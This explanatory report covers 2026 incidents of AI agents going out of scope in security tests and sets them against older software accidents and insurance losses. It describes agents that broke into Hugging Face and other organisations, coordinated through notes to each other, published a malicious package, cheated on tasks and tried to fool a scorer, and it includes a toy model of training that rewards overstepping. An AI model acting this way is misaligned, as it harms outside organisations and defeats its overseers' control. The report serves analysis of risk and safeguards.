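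It is uncertain how many of the 700 knew they were out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues checked this in only 10 to 30 of about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words long or close to it. To search the transcripts, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they took some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The quotations are still better evidence than the Replit agent's statements about panic, because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do.

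### Damage without a price

Hugging Face closed the two flaws that had let the agents run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Tampering with those could have spread the damage to everyone who downloads them.

A company can replace a password but can't take back private code that somebody has copied. After taking private data, the agents also moved some of it into public areas of Hugging Face, though they encrypted at least one file first. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

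Neither company seems to have published what the incident cost. Hugging Face had to pay for its own investigation and repairs, at least at first, although it had done nothing to cause the attack. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all work on the research model and the models derived from it, losing some of what it had spent on them. The only sum in the independent report is for the computing that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the records, worth roughly $400,000, which OpenAI provided free.

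Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Tests left open to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier before they could reach anyone else's systems. The tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta had no such barrier because staff had set them up wrongly and left them connected to the internet.

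Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a third for internal use only. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anyone can install software from PyPI, so the agent could not choose whose computers would run the package. The package resembled a worm in that respect, although people or their software had to fetch it.

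An agent in a misconfigured test may not know that it is doing harm. If it is told to attack a made-up company and finds a real one on the network, it can reasonably assume that the real company is part of the exercise. It may also notice that the target is real and carry on. The open connection is a fault in the test either way, and investigators can tell only from the agent's reasoning whether it also disregarded a limit.

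The two kinds of failure also need different fixes. Staff can disconnect a misconfigured test and check that it stays disconnected. But if agents are looking for a way out, they may just move to the next gap when staff close one, as OpenAI found between 5 and 8 July.

### Counting the other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to review what its agents had done elsewhere. On 17 September it disclosed six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The same month Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that tens of thousands of episodes were under review.

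By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected to need months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI said that in some cases the models had used internet access in unintended ways, and that in others it had not restricted them as it should have. It described the Hugging Face incident as the most severe it had found so far.

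On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

These figures measure different things, and none measures how many organisations suffered damage. An episode under review may turn out to be harmless, and one loss of control can lead to several notices. The July attack, for example, involved Hugging Face, Modal's customer and the unnamed company's user.

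The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. No court has tested this claim, but if it is true, people who have never used an AI agent may have lost some of their privacy, which would arguably be worse than the copying of Hugging Face's code. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and wants the court to order changes and payments. It also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigators, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

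By December 2026, no one had established the cost of any of these incidents. The companies that ran the tests hold most of the evidence, and some affected organisations learned of the activity only when OpenAI wrote to them.

### Seventy days

Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. The list had 59 entries at the end of October, covering July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

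The true delay is probably longer, because the list includes recent incidents only if somebody disclosed them quickly, and it omits those that companies have kept secret or not yet discovered. The list is also one vendor's selection, and it mixes small mishaps with serious break-ins.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack 12 days after the first action in Hugging Face's log, which is fast by this standard. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit. There was no outside victim to report the notes that agents had been leaving each other since 12 May, and OpenAI first described them publicly on 5 August, 85 days later. If other companies had known in May that agents could organise themselves this way, they could have checked their own tests, and Hugging Face would have had some reason to expect such an attack.

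## Whether the old cases are a fair guide to AI agents

The idea that a capable machine might do harm before anyone could correct it is older than computer networks. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture about it in December 1959. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the common belief that people can always control a machine because they built it. Draughts programs of the time could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but he thought they might understand it only after the machine had finished.

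One of Wiener's examples was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. To prevent this, he needs a way to stop the machine and needs to know in time that he should. Wiener compared the lack of such knowledge to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand up because he gets no feedback from them about his position.

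NotPetya crossed Maersk's network too fast for anyone to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was slower. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, reports that OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference dispelled the idea that the attack had been extremely fast. OpenAI could have shut its agents down at any point over several days, but it didn't know what they were doing.

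### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. Complex means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled means that one failure quickly causes the next, so people have little time to step in. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a think-tank study, applied the theory to military systems.

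The textbook example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes, and they made some mistakes in the meantime.

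Rare failures also become likely when they have enough chances to happen. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down a friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements. But with 60 Patriot batteries operating and coalition aircraft flying 41,000 missions, there were millions of occasions for a mistake. If a failure has probability *p* on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A one-in-a-million failure therefore has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million occasions and a 95% chance in three million.

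Knight Capital fits Perrow's theory well. A moved counter, a reused flag and one forgotten server did no harm separately, and the staff made matters worse by uninstalling the new code from the other seven servers. The Morris worm fits poorly, because its reinfection rule would have caused trouble even if everything else had gone right.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the attack on Hugging Face, but only half of the theory fits. Several faults did combine, including impossible tasks, very long running times and a service that let the agents leave each other notes. But the system was not tightly coupled, since almost two months passed between the first known note and the attack. The theory explains why people fail when they have no time to react, whereas OpenAI had time and missed the warnings.

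### The runaway gun

Scharre's main concern was how much damage a failing system can do before someone corrects it. He compared such a system to a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger (Common Dreams, 2021). In later slides, Scharre (2018) listed stock-market flash crashes as a precedent for this kind of accident.

He illustrated the point with three weapons that attack radars, supposing that all of them had the same fault of mistaking friendly radars for enemy ones. The first is a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The second can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but can hit only one target. The third, a drone that carries several missiles and needs no human approval to fire, could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Since the fault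 is the same, the difference in damage comes from how freely each weapon can act. The wrong guess that destroyed PocketOS's database would likewise have done nothing if the agent's token had covered only web addresses.

Scharre also argued that militaries should consider the total damage that all copies of a system could do, because a flaw in one is probably in the others. Thousands of people, by contrast, are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

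### The comparison with the Morris worm

In August 2026 Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called the Hugging Face attack "the most consequential hack" since the Morris worm, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). Joyce was comparing their importance as turning points, while the Foundation for American Innovation compares the lessons people can learn from them. Neither comparison shows that the two accidents worked in the same way, and they differed in some respects. Morris wanted his worm to spread and misjudged how fast it would reinfect the same machines, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in their sandboxes. The worm reached thousands of computers across the Internet, while the agents concentrated on one company and used a few others along the way.

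A better argument for the comparison is that software makers usually find it easy to test that a program does its job and hard to test that it respects limits nobody wrote down. For example, the harm from Welchia's pings showed up only on a busy network.

Developers face the same problem when they train AI agents by rewarding high scores. A computer can score many results instantly, for example by comparing the flag an agent submits with the correct one. But to judge whether the agent respected the user's unstated wishes, someone has to examine everything it did and know what the user would have wanted.

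A toy model shows how checks and penalties affect whether training encourages an agent to overstep its limits. Suppose the agent has tried every permitted method and failed. It can stop and score 0, or it can overstep. Let *q* be the chance that overstepping works, *c* the chance that a check catches it, and *L* the penalty for being caught, with a score of 1 for a success that nobody catches. The average score for overstepping is (1 − *c*)*q* − *cL*. With no checks, this is positive whenever overstepping has any chance of working, so training encourages overstepping. If overstepping works half the time and checks catch one case in ten, the penalty must be more than 4.5 times the reward before stopping scores better. If checks catch half the cases, a penalty of just over half the reward is enough.

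OpenAI's own explanation of the July attack follows this pattern. The company found that broken training tasks had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Wiener anticipated this problem when he warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about, if the game's rules left those things out.

The same gap appears in small, everyday tasks. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The agent discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list, something most people would not think to forbid.

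Professional testers can also leave out a limit. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents attack simulated networks and gave them access to the open internet to download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed several off-limits systems but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Some agents then acted against real targets. According to IT Brief UK, AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed, and also blames the agents' persistence in pursuing their objective.

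### Whether newer models keep to their scope better

Even if the argument about training is right, it may still be possible to teach agents restraint. Developers can write down limits, build tasks that tempt an agent to break them, and penalise it when it does. If this works, newer models should overstep less, but the measurements are mixed.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its main model from September 2026, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less favourable results from independent testers.

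AISI, one of those testers, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates for a pre-release version of Astra and for Sol. The Decoder reported that AISI had also tested several models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, that is, for using shortcuts or prohibited actions to find a flag.

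| Test | Earlier or less capable model | Newer or more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
| AISI: cheated on cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.4, 14.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.6% |
| AISI: cheated on cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, 9.1% | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% |

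Both results for Astra could be correct because the tests measured different things. A rate of 0% means that the behaviour did not appear in a particular set of tasks, and a model can learn to respect the kind of limit that its developer tests while ignoring others. AISI also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. Its rates are therefore more relevant to the developers' own tests, which often run without those filters, and do not show what an ordinary customer would see.

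The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% might reflect greater skill as much as greater willingness to attack, because the rate of completed attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the rate of success. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, the rates of completed attacks would be much the same as those observed. AISI's summary reports only that attack activity was more frequent, which doesn't show whether skill or willingness increased. The distinction matters little to the victim, since a model that becomes more skilful without becoming more restrained will also do more damage.

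The differences in the cheating tests are too small to show a trend. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, so chance alone could move its rate by about three percentage points either way.

AISI's July accident provides another, unplanned comparison between two models. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them. One of those ten runs was Sol's, with two of the actions, and the other nine were from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Out-of-scope actions therefore occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). The numbers are small, and the two models may not have had the same tasks.

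OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This suggests that progress on keeping models within scope can stall or reverse between versions. It also shows that a developer can measure the problem and delay a release because of it, which nobody did with Knight's router.

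The benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues and by Caldwell and colleagues also suggest that a model's skill is a poor predictor of its restraint. Restraint seems to depend on how developers train and instruct a model, so it won't necessarily improve as models become more skilled. OpenAI lists unauthorised action by the model as a route to severe harm, separate from misuse by criminals.

### Where agents differ from older code

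None of the older programs could reconsider what it was doing. Scharre contrasts such systems with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve more than five, and reported a malfunction. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". In a footnote, he allows that a future general AI might consider the wider context, but adds that it could bring more serious problems of its own.

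Agents can now notice that something is wrong. One agent in the July attack wrote, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not," as quoted in Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. The old cases may be too pessimistic in this respect, because a worm stops on its own only if its author programmed it to. But most of the agents on the message board joined the attack anyway, so their ability to reconsider did little to limit it.

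The old cases probably understate the risk from an AI agent's ability to adapt. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a 2026 preprint by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues in a Toronto-led team, points out that fixed code fails where the flaw it needs is absent, whereas an agent can try something else. The Morris worm could infect only two kinds of computer, and Slammer needed one database program. Accidental limits like these would hold back an agent much less.

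But older defences still apply. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the July attack was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its methods. It recommends isolating any machine that executes code and giving software narrow credentials that expire quickly. These measures do not require predicting which flaw an attacker will use.

Worms also had to break in, while many agents start with access their users gave them. Knight Capital and CrowdStrike are therefore better precedents than Slammer for an agent that works in a company's own systems. This is somewhat reassuring, because an owner who grants access can also restrict it, a choice that victims of worms did not have.

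Many agents share one model, much as every copy of Slammer shared the same code. Unlike copies of a worm, though, agents that share a model often behave differently in identical conditions. Most of Mythos 5's runs in AISI's July test stayed in scope. A low rate of overstepping still gives little protection when there are many copies. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 3% chance of going out of scope, about 30 will, and the chance that none does is practically zero. If the agents can communicate, as they did in July, their failures are no longer independent.

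### Whether the design explains the behaviour

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the idea that AI "went rogue". He blames the loop on which agents run, in which a program carries out whatever a language model proposes. The model produces plausible text, which need not respect human norms, whereas a junior engineer would understand that stealing the answers defeats the purpose of a security test. Newport compares these agents to a dog with a weed trimmer strapped to it, and thinks the person who attached the trimmer should take the blame for any damage.

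He adds that other powerful systems do not cause this worry. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Cicero plays the board game Diplomacy, but neither has tried to break into anything.

If Newport is right, the old cases become more relevant, since they too were engineering failures in which the software itself had no malice. His comparison with AlphaFold and Cicero is less persuasive, because those systems do one kind of task and have few ways to affect anything else, while companies want agents because they can do many kinds of work. One of Newport's readers replied that it would be impractical at scale to have a person approve each step, and that developers should run agents responsibly instead of abandoning them. The loop also can't be the whole explanation, because different models running in similar loops exceed their limits at very different rates.

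Newport also doubts that an agent's written reasoning reveals why it acts. He cites research showing that models sometimes invent a plausible rationale, and suggests that they may be repeating science fiction from their training data. His doubt is a good reason not to treat a remark like "We should not" as evidence of a conscience, but it matters less for predicting behaviour. Another reader pointed out that describing the agents as believing a scorer would check their methods predicts that, without that belief, they would not have tried so hard to deceive the scorer. An experimenter could test this by telling agents that there is no check.

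Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* records a related dispute. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. They are describing different parts of the event, since the goal was within the agents' scope but the means were not.

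### Whether careless operators are to blame

Newport calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent hacking tools and leave it unwatched for days, and wants the law to hold companies liable for the damage. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring each agent's whole sequence of actions. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thought OpenAI should have physically separated its tests from the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents in AISI's accident attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no filters.

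Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, sees a harder problem. She wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this, and that the best engineers still do not know how to prevent one. Both views can be true, because nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will not try to exceed its limits, but people do know how to disconnect a computer and monitor what it does. OpenAI and AISI had each left a route to the internet, so neither accident shows that careful isolation would have failed. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert, whereas OpenAI learned of its agents' role a week after their attack ended.

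Negligence was a factor in older cases too. The SEC blamed Knight's managers far more than its code, and British regulators did the same at Citigroup. But Saxe also noted that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years without such consequences, and attributed the change to the models' greater skill. Precautions that were adequate for a weaker model can become negligent as models improve, even if nobody alters them.

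### Whether cheap accidents help

An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that people should treat an accident like the Hugging Face attack as a gift. It says the Morris worm, released by a student who meant no harm, showed Americans where their networks were weak before a hostile attacker did, and with less damage. Perrow thought society should redesign or abandon some dangerous technologies. The essay replies that an occasional accident may cost less than a redesign, and that failures teach people how to prevent worse ones.

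Some evidence supports this. After the July attack, OpenAI slowed its research and greatly increased its monitoring of agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its own tests.

The history in the essay shows how slow such repairs can be. CERT began with four part-time workers, some of whom had no background in security. Teams in different countries then took more than 15 years to build enough trust and common practice to work together. The author doubts that anyone will have that long to prepare for agents. Warnings also help only if people act on them, and many companies had not acted on WannaCry when NotPetya arrived.

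## How large an accident with AI agents could be

Few agent accidents have a published cost, so nobody can predict the size of the next one from past losses alone. But the parts of an accident are easier to estimate separately. For a program that repeats an action, the direct loss is the loss per minute times the time to stop. For one that spreads, it is the number of systems reached times the average loss per system, which is roughly how Weaver and Paxson arrived at their $50 billion worm. Losses that customers and other outsiders suffer come on top, and whatever the owner can restore comes off:

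total loss = direct loss + losses passed on − value restored

The direct loss also can't exceed the value of everything the software can reach. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds and could then do no more damage to it.

Suppose a shop's AI agent starts paying out $50 refunds that nobody asked for, 100 of them a minute. The shop loses $5,000 a minute, or $3 million if nobody notices for ten hours. If it gets half the money back, it loses $1.5 million. If the payment system caps refunds at $20,000 in any 24 hours, they stop after four minutes, even if nobody has noticed the problem.

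As an example of an accident that spreads, suppose a faulty update makes a coding agent delete databases at 2,000 firms, at an average cost of $50,000 per firm. The direct loss is $100 million. If 80% of the firms have a backup that the agent can't reach, and a backup cuts a firm's loss by 90%, the direct loss falls to $28 million. The 400 firms without a backup bear $20 million of that. If customers lose as much as the firms do, the total is $56 million.

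Errors in the parts of the estimate multiply. If three parts are each off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is more typically off by a factor of about seven. Losses passed on to other companies are especially hard to estimate. The NotPetya supply-chain study put them at four times the direct losses, but the study's dollar figure is unreliable.

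### The cases side by side

An asterisk marks a figure that is disputed, modelled or based on a single account. The table leaves out accidents with too few published details, such as those in the misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta.

| Case | Reach | Loss | Time to notice | Time to stop | What capped the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm | About 100 computers | Restarts by hand | Overnight | Overnight | Emergency stop message |
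| Morris worm, 1988 | A few thousand computers* | $100,000 to $10 million* | About 5 hours | Days at most sites, about a month in all | Incompatible systems, then repairs |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 computers | No reliable figure | Under an hour | About an hour at many sites | Shortage of new machines and network capacity |
| Welchia on the Navy's network, 2003 | Two thirds to three quarters of the network* | No figure | Unknown | Under two days | Containment by staff |
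| Stuxnet, from 2009 | Over 100,000 computers | About 1,000 centrifuges*, plus cleanup | About a year | Up to three years | Target checks and a stop date |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 4 million trades | $460 million | Almost at once | 45 minutes | Staff halted the orders |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Up to 10,000 computers an hour | $4 billion* | Hours | Same day | A kill switch, found by accident |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 7,000 companies* | Several billion dollars, perhaps $10 billion* | Unknown | Minutes to hours at Maersk* | Shortage of machines on connected networks |
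| Citigroup, 2022 | $1.4 billion of shares | $48 million | Under 14 minutes | 14 minutes | Hard blocks, slow selling and cancellation |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers* | $5.4 billion at 500 companies* | Under 78 minutes | 78 minutes | Withdrawal of the file |
| Replit, 2025 | One database | No figure | Under a day* | Unknown | A rollback |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | One tool in one region | No figure | Unknown | 13-hour outage* | The tool's minor role |
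| PocketOS, 2026 | One database and its backups | No figure | Under 10 minutes | 9 seconds | An off-site backup |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 41 production workers and some outside accounts | No figure | Up to 4 days at Hugging Face, 11 at OpenAI | 2½ to 4 days | An unexplained shutdown, then a lockout |
| AISI's test, 2026 | 19 out-of-scope actions | No figure | Unknown | Under an hour from the first alert | Staff ended the runs |

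The estimated size of an accident as fast as Slammer or the deletion at PocketOS depends on what the software can reach and what the owner can restore. In slower accidents, like those at Knight and Hugging Face, the time it takes to notice the problem and stop it matters more.

Anyone estimating the dollar cost of an accident with AI agents has to rely on figures from older software, which are also uncertain. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty file cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, several times Parametrix's estimate for the 500 largest companies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents.

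### Why an average of past losses misleads

Losses from accidents tend to follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Wealth is distributed this way too. The richest of 1,000 people can account for most of the group's average wealth, while the tallest hardly affects its average height.

In a simple model, a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer. Of 1,000 accidents that cost at least $1 million each, about 900 would cost less than $10 million.

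| Size of loss | Accidents | Average loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 900 | $2.6 million | $2.3 billion |
| $10 million to $100 million | 90 | $26 million | $2.3 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 9 | $256 million | $2.3 billion |

Each tenfold band adds the same amount to the total, and the one remaining accident costs more than $1 billion. But someone who had seen only 100 of these accidents would have a 90% chance of missing that one. The average cost of those 100 would usually underestimate the average for all the accidents, and it would jump after the first very large one.

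The general formula gives the chance that a loss exceeds *x* as (*x*/*m*)^(−α), where *m* is the smallest loss counted and α is the tail index. The rule above has an index of 1. A lower index means a heavier tail. At an index of 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses never stabilizes as more losses are added.

Published estimates of the tail index for cyber losses are below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports values of 0.6 to 0.7 from two earlier studies. At those values, a loss ten times larger is only four to five times rarer, so losses in each tenfold size range add at least twice as much to the expected total as those in the range below. The same paper gives about 1 for one set of fire losses and 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses, so cyber losses appear to have a heavier tail than either. For banks' operational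 losses, which include trading errors like Citigroup's, it reports indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 and also found that they were mostly of the infinite-mean type, regardless of sector.

The loss from an accident can't exceed the world's total wealth, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the largest possible loss. If losses start at $1 million and have an index of 0.65, the average is about $30 million when the largest possible loss is $1 billion, and about $160 million when it is $100 billion. We can't tell from past cases which maximum is right.

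These indices may not apply to AI agents. They come from cyber losses that occurred before companies gave agents access to their systems, and any estimate of a tail depends on a few very large cases. They are a good reason to distrust an average, but we can't use them to calculate the chance of a $10 billion agent accident.

### Ten thousand firms with the same fault

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1-in-10,000 chance every year of losing $1 million to a faulty agent. Their combined expected loss is $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that no firm has such a loss in a given year and a 37% chance that exactly one does. More than five firms would have one in the same year only about once in 1,700 years.

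If all the firms use the same agent and it fails everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $1 million a year. But the firms lose nothing in 9,999 years out of 10,000 and $10 billion in the remaining one. A century without an accident would be almost no evidence of safety, because it has a 99% chance of happening even if the fault is present.

Artzt and deVadoss point out in *Agentic AI and the law* that insurance depends on largely independent losses, so that many customers' premiums pay for a few customers' claims. An insurer of the independent firms could get through nearly any year with $5 million in reserve. It would need $10 billion to insure the firms that fail together, although the fair premium is the same $100 per firm.

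Using several suppliers makes the worst year less bad. If the firms divide equally among four agents with unrelated faults, the largest likely loss falls to $2.5 billion, but a loss of that size happens four times as often, so the expected loss doesn't change. The benefit is that insurers, repair staff and customers can absorb a smaller shock more easily.

The real market is somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. They also say that one fault might not stop everything, because each supplier offers several families of models that fail in different ways and most application developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup. A backup model helps with an outage but can't undo a deletion. Copies of the same model can also behave differently, as AISI's accident in July showed.

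### What insurers are excluding

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused many losses at once. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* gives his number as 1,000 losses, while Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives it as 10,000 claims. At $400 million each, those would total $400 billion or $4 trillion, though Kalinich probably didn't mean that every loss would be so large.

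The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also warned that flaws in widely used AI models could cause losses across industries and countries, and that existing catastrophe models handle such losses poorly (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

Insurers have responded partly by writing exclusions for AI, like the ones they already use for war. *The coverage gap*, published by aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard liability policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard American policy wording, published forms for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators had approved more than 80%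 of the AI exclusion forms filed by insurers.

General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and advertising claims by outsiders. A firm whose own agent deletes its database would instead claim on its cyber insurance, and cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August 2026 that they were mostly clarifying how existing policy wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. The insurer QBE called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".

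Cyber insurance may still not cover accidents caused by AI agents. Policies are usually written for attacks by an intruder, but an agent like the one at PocketOS uses valid credentials, so there may be no event that triggers payment. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Reuters also found some insurers discussing exclusions for cases where a single model causes losses at many organisations, and Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb already excludes such "widespread" incidents. A firm insured against its own agent's mistake might therefore not be covered if the same mistake happened at many firms.

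By November, two trade publications were describing a wider retreat from covering AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she benefits if they see a problem. These accounts don't necessarily contradict Reuters, which was describing cyber policies.

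An insurance exclusion is weak evidence that an accident is likely, because insurers have reason to exclude any risk they have not charged for. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Dedicated AI policies offered limits of up to $50 million, about a ninth of Knight's loss. Insurance does not reduce the direct loss, but it makes a firm less likely to go bankrupt and leave part of that loss to its creditors and customers.

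### A hundred-billion-dollar scenario

A report by Trout and colleagues describes a disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and reduces American economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, calls this a scenario rather than a forecast and notes that critics have pointed to AIUC's commercial interest in selling AI insurance. People from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI also co-wrote the report, though most of them did not endorse every claim.

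The report does not specify which failure would cause the $100 billion of damage or how many firms it would hit. Ordinary business losses would reach that sum if 100,000 firms, about 14 times as many as NotPetya is said to have attacked, lost an average of $1 million each.

Most of the scenario's cost arises after the accident, as insurers withdraw cover for AI, companies stop adopting it, governments restrict it and investors pull out. Trout and colleagues compare this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers stopped covering terrorism, leaving some construction projects and airlines unable to operate. By their figures, the attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, less than three times the direct loss of $56 billion in lives and property. In the AI scenario, the total would have to be at least 20 times the direct loss.

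The comparison therefore supports the idea that indirect losses can exceed direct ones, but not a multiplier of this size. Trout and colleagues also cite studies of cyber catastrophes with losses in the trillions, and argue that the American economy now depends heavily on investment in AI. A fall in AI share prices could be very costly, but investors could lose confidence for other reasons, so counting the whole fall as damage done by agents would be misleading.

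The same report recommends that risk modellers start producing formal AI scenarios, with defined events and estimates of the largest probable loss. Its own figure illustrates why that work matters and was not produced by such modelling. By the report's rough estimate, catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and they would cover almost nothing above $50 billion.

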